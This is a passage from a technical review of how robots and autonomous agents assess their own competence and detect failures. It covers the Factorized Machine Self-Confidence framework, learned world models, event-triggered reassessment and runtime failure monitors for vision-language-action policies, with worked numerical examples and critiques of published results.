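Pohland and Tomlin then asked LLaMA 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to explain the low scores. They had created each lunar test image with one of six known problems, so they could check its explanations. The table gives the share of correct explanations with the original image alone and with a counterfactual from the closest familiar image.

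| Cause of the low score | Original only | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | 8% | 21% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7% |
| Contrast | 6% | 12% |
| Saturation | 1% | 14% |
| Noise | 6% | 82% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 87% |
| Average | 19% | 37% |

Most of the improvement is on noisy images. The high figure for pixelation without a counterfactual may only mean that the language model often gave pixelation as the cause, whatever the real problem was. On the speed signs, it almost never identified the unfamiliar 20 km/h limit, with or without a counterfactual.

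After further training on a few thousand images with correct explanations, the language model gave the correct explanation at least about 98 percent of the time from the original image alone, and counterfactuals no longer helped. But this training used the same six causes as the test, so the result shows that a model can learn to recognize listed problems. Counterfactuals are most valuable for problems that aren't on the list. Pohland and Tomlin did not test whether people find the images useful. Even a good explanation only explains the competency score, so correcting the brightness won't necessarily correct the classifier's answer.

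### Conditions nobody listed in advance

Daftry and colleagues argue that engineers can anticipate some of the conditions a robot will meet, but never all of them. An omitted condition can make a wrapper's bound badly wrong. For example, the nine impairments in the traffic-sign test don't include snow covering a sign. Suppose snow covers the sign in one in 1,000 calibration images in a "clear daylight" leaf, and the network always fails on those images. These failures add only 0.1 percentage points to the leaf's failure rate. On a morning when snow covers half the signs, the network fails at least half the time, but the wrapper still gives the same low bound.

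More data helps only if it includes the operating condition in question. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the inputs with the largest effect on accuracy may be rare in a representative sample and difficult to collect. Learning from errors has the same limitation. Rabiee and colleagues' model caught more than 70 percent of navigation failures in a new simulated environment, but most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples.

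A system can at least check whether its surroundings resemble its past experience. MindfuL does this with relative entropy, which measures how far one mix of topics is from another:

relative entropy = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a topic's share of the new scene and q is its share of past experience. Suppose past experience is 80 percent sunny, 15 percent rainy and 5 percent dark. A scene with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent has a relative entropy of 0.03, while one with shares of 10, 10 and 80 percent has 1.97. Avionics International reports that the software alerts the operator when the value is statistically significant. A broken sensor can also set off the alert, since its data no longer resemble the training data. The formula can only compare topics that the system has already learned, so it can detect a new kind of scene only if that scene produces an unusual mix of them.

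The wrapper's third component, the check on scope, has a similar purpose, but neither the traffic-sign study nor the blood-cell study included one, because all their data were within scope. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a version that compares batches of 50 images with the training data and converts the difference into an estimated error rate, using a curve fitted to blurred and foggy images. For a traffic-sign network, the estimates were 0 to 0.11 on traffic signs and 0.88 to 1 on house numbers, where every answer is wrong. For a network that detects people, they were about 0.44 on an unfamiliar collection of street scenes. Fraunhofer IESE doesn't give the network's real error rate on those scenes, so the estimate may reflect their unfamiliarity more than the network's incompetence. A batch also takes five seconds to fill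 at ten images a second.

A robot can learn whether an unfamiliar place is also a difficult one by asking a person. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that looks for people and compares each place with those it has seen before. If the place is new, the robot asks a human whether it is performing well and stores the answer. On recordings from an office building, the system learned that it could detect people in corridors but not in a laboratory, where they were sitting or partly hidden behind desks. On a second trip, it no longer had to ask. But the robot stores its competence by place, while the difficulty in the laboratory came from people's positions. If someone were sitting on the floor of a familiar corridor, the robot could easily miss them and still rate itself competent.

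## How an autonomous agent assesses a task before starting

Records of past performance are of limited use to a dispatcher deciding whether to send a driverless truck down roads it has never driven. But if the truck's software has a model of how the roads, the truck and any hazards behave, it can simulate the trip many times before leaving and count how often the truck succeeds. Israelsen and colleagues developed a framework for such assessments, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, and illustrated it with the example of a doughnut truck that must avoid a motorcycle gang.

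### The delivery as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- **States.** For the truck, a state is the combination of its own position and the gang's.
- **Actions.** At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is.
- **Transition model.** This gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there.
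- **Rewards.** Reaching the destination earns 1,000 points, being caught costs 1,000, and every other step costs 100.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 1,000 points received four steps from now count as 1,000 × 0.9⁴, or about 656. A state's value is the expected discounted total reward from that state.

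A solver is an algorithm that looks for a good policy. Value iteration finds the best one by repeatedly going through every state and action, which takes too long for large problems. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible actions from the current state, up to a set number of steps ahead (the search depth). It is much faster, but its policy is only approximately the best.

In this version of the problem, the truck always has the gang's correct location, which would require perfect roadside sensors. The framework can also handle uncertain positions, but it assesses only the quality of the truck's decisions and assumes that the truck's perception is reliable.

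### The five factors

A truck can fail because the roads are dangerous, its plan is poor, or its model of the gang is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues therefore divide the assessment into five factors.

| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the agent translate the user's wishes correctly into a task? | Uncertainty about which risks the dispatcher accepts |
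| Model and data validity | Is the agent's model close enough to the real world? | A coarser division of the roads and of time |
| Solver quality | Is the method of finding a policy good enough for this task? | Less simulation during the search |
| Outcome assessment | Do the likely outcomes meet the standard? | A tighter deadline or a detour |
| Historical performance | What does experience with similar tasks suggest? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

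Only outcome assessment and solver quality have complete methods for computing them. For model validity, Israelsen and colleagues suggest testing how well the transition model fits the logs of past trips, but a truck has no such logs before its first trip on a new road network. For user intent, they know of no technique that checks whether a task description includes everything relevant. Historical performance could help detect changes that the designers did not foresee. For example, if fuel became expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and ambush them instead, and other trucks' experience could reveal this.

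### Outcome assessment

To assess the likely outcomes, the agent simulates the task many times with its chosen policy and records a result z for each run, such as the total reward. The evaluator sets a target z*, the lowest acceptable result. The agent then divides the weighted gains above the target by the weighted losses below it:

ratio = Σ (z − z*)^α over runs above the target / Σ (z* − z)^α over runs below the target

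The exponent α determines how much the size of a gain or loss matters. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 for falling into a crater and loses 1 for each move. In 90 of 100 simulated runs, it reaches the goal in 40 moves and ends at +60. In the other 10, it falls into a crater after 10 moves and ends at −110. With a target of 0, the ratios are as follows:

| α | Gains | Losses | Ratio |
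|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 90 × 60 = 5,400 | 10 × 110 = 1,100 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 90 × 60² = 324,000 | 10 × 110² = 121,000 | 2.7 |

At α = 0, the formula counts runs, and a ratio of 9 means nine successes for every failure. The robot's estimated competency, its probability of meeting the target, is then 0.9. A higher α gives rare large losses more weight, so the ratio falls.

Israelsen and colleagues prefer α = 1 because people can understand it as the average gain compared with the average loss. They convert the ratio to a score between −1 and 1, which in its simplest form is

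score = (gains − losses) / (gains + losses)

For the robot, this is (5,400 − 1,100) / 6,500, or 0.66. A score of 0 means that gains and losses balance.

This score is not the probability of meeting the target. In one of the framework's test cases, results of +25 and −5 are equally likely, so the chance of meeting the target is 50 percent. The ratio is 5, however, which gives a score of 0.67, almost the same as the robot's. An operator who cares mainly about whether the robot falls into a crater would also need the α = 0 figure.

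The score is also 1 whenever every simulated run beats the target, by any margin. If all 100 runs succeed, the true failure rate in the simulator could still be as high as about 3 percent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. The score doesn't include this uncertainty, so an agent should also report the number of runs.

In one delivery problem, Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with the best possible policy. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, so the score was negative. Since no better policy existed, the negative score was due to the task itself. On three other maps, the score rose as the roads offered more escape routes and paths to the destination.

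### Why the agent's own value function is not enough

The value that a solver already estimates for each state is only an average, so requiring a minimum value would not distinguish a robot that sometimes falls into a crater from one that never does. Ignoring discounting, the crater robot averages +43 points per run, and a robot that safely ended every run at exactly +43 would have the same value.

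The numbers also depend on rewards that designers adjust until the agent behaves well. Doubling every reward doubles the value without changing the best policy. A target of zero can also mean very different things. In the truck example, each step subtracts 100 points and arrival adds 1,000, so a successful trip of 10 steps totals zero. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version in which a vehicle escorts a VIP past a hostile pursuer. Each step in that version subtracts 1 point, so a successful trip would total zero after 1,000 steps.

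The framework therefore keeps the assessment separate from the rewards that guide the agent's decisions. The evaluator can score delivery time, captures or damaged doughnuts directly. Israelsen and colleagues would ideally like a policy with a higher value to get a higher score, but their ratio doesn't guarantee this. A policy that always ended at +1 would score 1, while the crater robot's policy scores 0.66 despite its much higher average.

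### Solver quality

A low outcome score can also result from a poor policy. On the map with the most escape routes, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver before it had finished, and the outcome score dropped to −1 even though the roads were no more dangerous than before. Solver quality is meant to distinguish this case from a difficult task.

The natural comparison is with the best possible policy, but an agent that had it would not need an approximate one. Israelsen and colleagues compare the agent's solver with a "trusted" solver instead, which uses more time or computing power than the agent has in operation. This takes three steps:

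1. Before deployment, the trusted solver solves a range of sample tasks, and simulations show what total rewards its policies earn.
2. A surrogate model, in this case a pair of small neural networks, learns to predict the average and spread of those rewards from features of the task.
3. Before a new task, the agent simulates its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction, without running the trusted solver.

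The comparison between the agent's solver and the trusted one depends on how much their reward distributions overlap, which solver has the higher average, and how large the gap between the averages is. Overlap alone would be misleading. If one solver always earns about 1 point and the other about 2, their results hardly overlap, but the difference is trivial when rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score runs from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 means the agent's solver is as good as the trusted one.

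The range of rewards strongly affects the score. In a made-up example, the same pair of distributions scored 0.667 with a range of 5 and 0.002 with a range of 0.05. The range is set by the highest and lowest rewards among the sample tasks, so one extreme task could pull all the scores toward 1 and make a weak solver look adequate. The method also describes each distribution only by its average and spread, although the truck's rewards form two separate clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures.

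Israelsen and colleagues first tested the score without the surrogate, running the solvers directly on two road networks. On a network with 13 intersections, search depths of 6 to 10 were about as good as the trusted depth of 9, and depths of 1 to 3 were much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, only depths of 22 and 28 matched the trusted depth of 25. Depths of 7 and 10 did very badly there, so a solver that is adequate on a small network may not be adequate on a larger one. Searching deeper didn't always help, though. A depth of 1 scored 0.83 on the large network, better than depths of 4 to 19, probably because a solver with moderate foresight predicts the gang's approach and delays the truck, which loses points at every step.

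They then used the surrogate to vary how reliably the truck took its intended road. A solver with a depth of 3 did slightly better than the trusted solver, which had a depth of 8, when the truck took that road 25 percent of the time, and slightly worse at 75 percent, so the trusted solver is a reference point and not always the better choice. The surrogate learned from 341 random road networks and used only two features, the number of intersections and the reliability of the truck's movements. Israelsen and colleagues note that how far the truck and the gang start from the destination probably matters too.

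As an overall check, they simulated one delivery on each of the 341 networks. Deliveries succeeded more often on networks where both scores were high. This is encouraging, but the same simulator produced both the scores and the deliveries, so the check could not test whether it models real roads or gangs accurately.

### Learning the simulator from data

An agent with a wrong model of the world will be confident in a wrong assessment. Suppose the crater robot's simulator predicts a fall in 10 percent of runs, but loose ground raises the real rate to 50 percent. With the rewards unchanged, the agent reports a score of 0.66 when the correct score is −0.29. Running a million simulations instead of a hundred would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

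Engineers can write a simulator by hand or learn one from data. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained a neural network on recordings of a system taking random actions in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*. The network takes only the starting state and a policy, and predicts one state after another until the task ends. It keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its predictions include randomness, so repeated runs from the same start can end differently.

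They tested it on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart must move back and forth to keep a pole upright. In Pusher, a jointed arm must push a ball to a target. The table gives the Brier score of the success forecasts from their network and two simpler ones. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent would score 0.25.

| Task | Memory and randomness | Randomness only | Memory only |
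|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden changes in arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The network with both features did best in every test, and its forecasts were the best calibrated on Pusher. The network without randomness can only predict success or failure, so its Brier score equals the share of forecasts it got wrong. On the noisy CartPole, that share was 48.5 percent, barely better than random guessing.

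The best scores are harder to judge because Acharya and colleagues don't report how often the agents succeeded. If the arm succeeded in 90 percent of trials, always forecasting a 0.9 chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.09, about the same as their network's average of 0.088 on Pusher.

Forecasting the whole run lets users ask about more than success, because the same set of simulations can be used to evaluate many different standards. For one starting position, the simulations supported the statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds." Another question concerned the ball's speed, and the simulations gave a 4% chance that it would exceed 0.8 meters per second.

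The network represents randomness in the task but not its own possible errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) estimates those errors by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. On Pusher, this disagreement was highest when the starting states were outside the range of the training data, at 0.690 bits compared with 0.376 for ordinary starting states. Yet the forecast probability of success for the unfamiliar states was 84.3 percent, higher than the 75.2 percent for the noisy version of the task. An operator who saw only the forecasts would prefer the unfamiliar states to the noisy task, even though the networks disagreed most there. Without actual success rates, we can't tell whether 84.3 percent was too high.

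### Simulators that are too optimistic

Newer learned simulators, usually called world models, generate video of what a robot's cameras would see. Many predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot movements, for example by loosening the grip, and carried them out to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model gave a success value above 0.5 to about 80 percent of 484 confirmed failures. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.495, no better than guessing.

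World models sometimes predict success for actions that fail, and their training data are a likely cause. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, although the world model showed a clean lift. It attributes the mistake to training on mostly successful examples, which leads the model to generate the usual outcome even when the actions should produce a different one. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline model often showed failed grasps as successful.

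Xu and colleagues added the altered movements, both failed and successful, to the training data. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30 percent, and the AUROC rose to 0.743. But the model also rejected 38 percent of the successful movements, up from 31 percent. On another set of tasks, it rated only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but it also rated 99 percent of successes as failures. A simulator can therefore rate fewer failures as successes just by predicting failure more often, which doesn't make its forecasts more informative.

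World models can also fail to detect when a task becomes too hard. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of similar scenes that differ in something like an object's position or size, where the robot succeeded much less often in one than in the other. In one set of tests, seven world models understated the difference in success rate in 95.2 percent of cases. An agent relying on such a model could report nearly the same competency for an easy scene and a hard one.

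Average success rates are easier to predict. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight robot policies whose success rates ranged from 29 to 85 percent in a conventional simulator. Its world model ranked all eight correctly and predicted their success rates with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. Another model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two other models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

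Researchers often report the correlation between predicted and real success rates instead. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 across 18 policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 across six. Correlation is useful for choosing between policies, but a simulator that added 20 points to every success rate would still have a correlation of 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator than in reality. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model also received each policy's actions from the real trial. An agent that hasn't started the task doesn't have these actions, which may contain clues about how the trial went, such as a second attempt at a grasp.

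Some agents forecast how well they will do without using a separate simulator. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), agents state before acting which of a task's requirements they expect to meet, much as language models can estimate their own chances of success. An agent can also repeat its assessment during the task, when events occur to which its model assigned a low probability.

### Whether the reports help people

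In a study by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 participants decided whether to authorize or cancel simulated doughnut deliveries. The penalty was heavy for approving a delivery that ended in capture and light for canceling. Participants who saw both the outcome and solver scores, translated into words, completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could let it drive itself, steer it themselves or abort the task. The task ended in failure if the robot fell into a crater, and debris could push it off course when it was driving itself. The rewards were the same as in the crater robot example above.

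Before some tasks, the robot reported very bad, bad, fair, good or very good confidence in reaching the goal. For one group of participants, these reports came from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulated runs with a target of 0. For the other group, the software picked them at random. Every participant also did some tasks without reports. The formula printed in the paper cannot give a negative score with this target, so it cannot produce a "bad" report. Participants did get such reports, so the formula is probably a misprint of the framework's measure.

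Conlon and colleagues found significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with none. They call the effect moderate (Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1), but their test statistic and the 904 tasks imply a value of about 0.15, which researchers usually consider small. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is probably weaker than the very low p-value suggests.

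Participants aborted more tasks when they had reports, so part of the drop in failures may have come from giving up. Aborting could still be a good decision, because participants lost all 5 of a task's points if the robot failed but only 3 if they aborted. Aborting was therefore better than letting the robot drive when its chance of success was below 40 percent. Participants' stated trust in the robot's reliability and capability rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly. Better driving had a much larger effect on trust.

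The reports clearly influenced who drove. People steered more when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence, and they tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. Conlon and colleagues did not test whether informed reports led to fewer failures than random ones, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the content of the reports. Some participants had a robot that chose its moves at random half the time. If its informed reports came from simulations of the normal driving policy, as the description of the method suggests, those reports overstated what the robot could do.

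## Detecting failure while a robot is acting

A competency assessment made before a task can quickly become outdated. Debris may fall across the route, dust may degrade a sensor, or an operator may change the task, but the agent's estimate stays the same. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes repeating the assessment only when the agent observes something that its model did not predict. Repeating it at fixed intervals would waste computing power when nothing has changed, and some simulators are too slow for that.

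### Reassessment after a surprise

Their algorithm, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, has three steps:

1. Before the task, the agent simulates it many times. It stores the predicted distribution of a few chosen quantities at each time step, and uses the same simulations for the outcome assessment described in the previous section.
2. During the task, the agent compares each observation with the stored prediction for that step. It calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all the outcomes less likely than the one it observed.
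3. If the lowest index among the chosen quantities is below a threshold, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current state and reports a new assessment. Otherwise, it carries on.

For example, suppose the simulations predict 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 craters within sensor range, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.25, 0.45, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.01. If the robot sees three craters, the less likely outcomes are 0, 4 and 5, so the index is 0.11. If it sees four, only five is less likely and the index is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second observation triggers a new assessment.

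Even if the model is correct, the robot will see four or five craters 5 percent of the time. With two independent quantities like this, about 10 percent of steps would trigger a needless reassessment. Each one uses computing time but does little other harm, since the new assessment should be similar to the old one.

The algorithm uses surprise, a form of novelty detection, only to decide when to run the slower assessment of outcomes, because surprise doesn't show whether the task has become harder. An unexpectedly clear road is just as surprising as an unexpectedly blocked one.

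Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. It could see obstacles up to 10 squares away. The robot headed for the goal with the highest estimated confidence and could switch goals after a reassessment. They compared this method with assessing confidence only once, at the start, and with choosing a goal at random, and made 100 delivery attempts with each.

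When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, and there was no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, event-triggered assessment led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. Judging by the test statistics, the choice of method explained about 23 percent of the variation in deliveries in both settings.

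In a second test with a single goal, the researchers added and removed obstacles during the run. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier, as it should, but this does not show that its confidence matched its actual success rate.

These conditions were favorable. The robot's model matched the simulated world exactly except for the obstacles the robot didn't know about, and its sensors could correct the map before the robot reached a crater. If the model had been wrong about something like wheel slip, the surprise might have triggered a new assessment, but the new simulations would have contained the same error. The algorithm also can't respond to a change that doesn't affect the quantities it monitors.

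Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, extended the tests to live robots and examined how the threshold affects accuracy and the amount of computation needed. Their printed formula for outcome confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), where r is the ratio of gains to losses. Since r is never negative, the result can't be below 0.5, yet they label scores below 0.4 as "bad." They probably meant the logarithm of r, which would make the formula gains / (gains + losses).

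### The common form of a monitor for learned policies

A robot that folds towels usually has no accurate simulator of towels to compare its observations with. Many such robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained largely on human demonstrations that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are widely used examples. These models fail often enough to need monitoring. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA succeeded in 53.6 percent of runs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and π0 in 80.4 percent.

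Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, set out a general form that fits most monitors of these policies. At each step t, the monitor calculates a score from everything observed so far in the run. The alarm time is the first step at which the score exceeds a threshold:

alarm time = first t at which score(run up to t) > threshold

If the score never exceeds the threshold, there is no alarm. An alarm in a run that would have succeeded is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold triggers alarms earlier but also causes more false alarms. Engineers usually set the threshold from the scores of successful runs, sometimes with a statistical guarantee.

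Bhardwaj and colleagues score a monitor by a weighted sum of its false alarm rate and average alarm time, where lower is better, but they average the alarm time only over the failures it detects. A monitor that caught only one failure in a hundred, but caught it at the first step, would therefore score well. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a balanced time-weighted accuracy. Each detected failure scores the fraction of the run remaining when the alarm was raised, and each missed failure scores zero. They average these scores over the failed runs, then average the result with the fraction of successful runs that had no alarm.

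Suppose a monitor catches 8 of 10 failures, each halfway through the run, and raises a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful runs. It scores (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the first step scores about 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm.

An early average alarm time can be misleading. Diff-DAgger uses a policy's training loss as a measure of uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues tested it on π0, it caught 99 percent of failures, and its alarms came after only 16 percent of the run on average. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was only 0.531. With 99 percent of failures caught, that implies false alarms in about 93 percent of successful runs.

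### Signals from the planning of actions

Most of these policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it, and then plan again. If a robot plans 16 movements and executes 8, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. A large disagreement between these halves suggests erratic behavior. STAC, a monitor based on this idea, samples many plans at each step and measures the distance between the old and new distributions.

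A robot can also fail while following a consistent plan, for example by repeatedly reaching for the wrong object. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. The combined monitor, Sentinel, needs no examples of failure. Agia tested it in simulation and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

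STAC alone has done poorly in other groups' tests on vision-language-action models. Liu and colleagues found that it caught 94 percent of π0's failures, but their figures imply that it also raised false alarms in 78 percent of successful runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.477 for separating failed from successful simulated runs of π0.5, slightly worse than guessing. These results don't cover the complete Sentinel system, whose vision-language model is meant to catch failures that STAC misses.

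Vision-language models are slow for detecting failure during a run, though. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, used one with eight billion parameters to judge each frame of simulated runs. It took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 0.712, while their own small monitor took about a millisecond and scored 0.843. The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to the vision-language model because the whole run was flagged if even one frame was judged a failure.

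Another signal comes from how the policy constructs a plan. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) train policies to start with random movements and improve them step by step by climbing a learned function, which they call an energy. During training, they fix how steeply the energy should rise between the random movements and a demonstrated action, so the expected remaining rise is known at every point. Halfway there, for example, it should be 1.6 times the squared distance between the random starting point and the final action. If the multiple is 2.0 instead, the gap is 0.4. The monitor averages these gaps over all the refinement steps and raises an alarm if the average stays large.

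On simulated tasks, this score had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.843 for Diff-DAgger. It caught 77.9 percent of failures and gave false alarms in 8.5 percent of successful runs, while Diff-DAgger caught 61.3 percent and gave false alarms in 10.2 percent. Diff-DAgger did far better here than in Liu and colleagues' tests on the same family of policies, so the way they set the threshold may partly explain its very high false alarm rate in those tests.

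Zhang and colleagues pooled runs from the original tasks with runs under seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or a different starting position for the robot. Their policy succeeded 94.3 percent of the time on the original tasks but only 39 percent of the time with a different starting position. A score that only reflected the changed start would therefore partly predict failure in the pooled runs, even if it didn't distinguish which of the changed-start runs would fail. In 50 real runs of a block-stacking task, the scores from Zhang and colleagues' monitor separated early between successful and failed runs, while Diff-DAgger's overlapped for most of the run. However, engineers can't add Zhang and colleagues' monitor to an existing policy without retraining the policy.

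### Signals from the policy's activations

Park and colleagues describe SAFE, a 2025 monitor, as a small network that learns to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. To train it, engineers only have to label each run as a success or failure, rather than mark the moment of failure in every video. The drawback is that if a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE treats the correct grasp as part of the failure.

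Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same labels but pairs a failed run with a successful one. It requires the highest score in the failed run to exceed the highest score in the successful run by a margin. With a margin of 1, a peak of 0.7 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful run give a penalty of 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7, which training reduces. A second rule finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and requires the average after it to be higher than the average before it. Neither rule requires knowing when the failure happened.

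The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks that the monitors had not seen in training.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.878 | 0.972 |

Park and colleagues' method consistently outperformed the alternatives on new tasks, which are more relevant to a general-purpose robot than familiar ones. Park and colleagues say that it also beat every alternative on familiar tasks, but SAFE had the higher balanced accuracy on familiar cube tasks, 0.992 compared with 0.966.

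Neither monitor explains what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, with only a few of them active at once. For OpenVLA, about 40 to 50 of 16,384 features are active for each activation vector. Ahmed and colleagues give a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next," only if the name is correct at least 90 percent of the time the feature is active.

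Their monitor records which named features are active, how often they have been active recently, and how often they switch on and off. A logistic regression turns this record into a failure score, and three consecutive frames above the threshold raise an alarm. Because the score is a weighted sum, it can be split into the contributions of each named feature. In one failed run, the policy decided five times to close the gripper, but the feature for a grasped bowl never became active.

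On simulated tasks with π0.5, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991 and caught 99 percent of failures with 3 percent false alarms. A similar monitor on the full activations scored 0.988, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy. The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. The language model that wrote the explanations chose the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA.

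The results on a real robot were much weaker. In a task where the robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 (95 percent interval 0.44 to 0.95). One variant reached 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00), catching 8 of 11 failures and raising one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Ahmed and colleagues specified the variants in advance but singled this one out because it scored best, so 0.84 is probably too optimistic. In a cup-stacking task, the main monitor scored 0.60 and the best variant 0.70.

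### Estimated progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor uses the policy's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They train a linear regression on successful runs, labeling the start 1 and the end 0, so they need no failures and no human labels. The score is the difference between this estimate and the share that should remain at that time:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

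If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the estimate is 0.8, the robot is still at a stage it would normally reach at step 40, and the score is 0.3.

This design has a built-in delay. If the robot gets stuck at step 40, its estimate stays at 0.8 and the score rises by only 1/200 per step. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm comes just after step 100, about 60 steps after the robot got stuck. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms on slow but successful runs.

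In simulation, the monitor separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.930 for SAFE, which also trained on 300 failed runs. The monitor's calculation took 0.026 milliseconds because it uses activations that the policy has already computed. With false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, the monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19 percent of them by halfway, 54 percent by three quarters and 64 percent by the end.

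Some of this performance may come from measuring elapsed time. Even if the estimate never changed, the score would keep rising, so a failed run that continued to the time limit would end with a high score. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their monitor with one that uses only elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues test such a rule, which raises an alarm once a run lasts longer than 95 percent of successful runs. Its alarms came a median of 49 to 158 steps after the failure, depending on the tasks, compared with 10 to 28 steps for their own monitor.

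Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 across six tasks on a real robot arm for separating normal moments from those after a failure, the highest of any method they tested. But their figures for the individual tasks average 0.72. Averaged the same way, logpZO, which measures how unusual the activations are and also needs no examples of failure, scores 0.76 instead of the 0.69 they report. The reported averages may pool the moments from all six tasks, which would explain the difference but give longer runs more weight.

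On the task of pouring coffee beans without spilling any, the AUROC was 0.26, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a small spill may barely change the activations. A robot can also spill beans while staying exactly on schedule, and a monitor based on progress would miss the spill. Strangely, the AUROC was 0.84 when they left this task out of the training data. With only 20 runs per task, it is hard to say how much of that difference is due to chance.

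### Predicted consequences of the next action

ReAP, Liu and colleagues' monitor, predicts what a planned action will do. It has two parts, both trained on successful and failed runs. A detector estimates the risk of failure from features of the current camera images. A predictor uses those features and the planned movements to predict what the features will be afterwards, and estimates the risk from that prediction. Either part can raise an alarm before the robot moves. The monitor doesn't use the policy's activations, so it can work with a policy whose internals are inaccessible.

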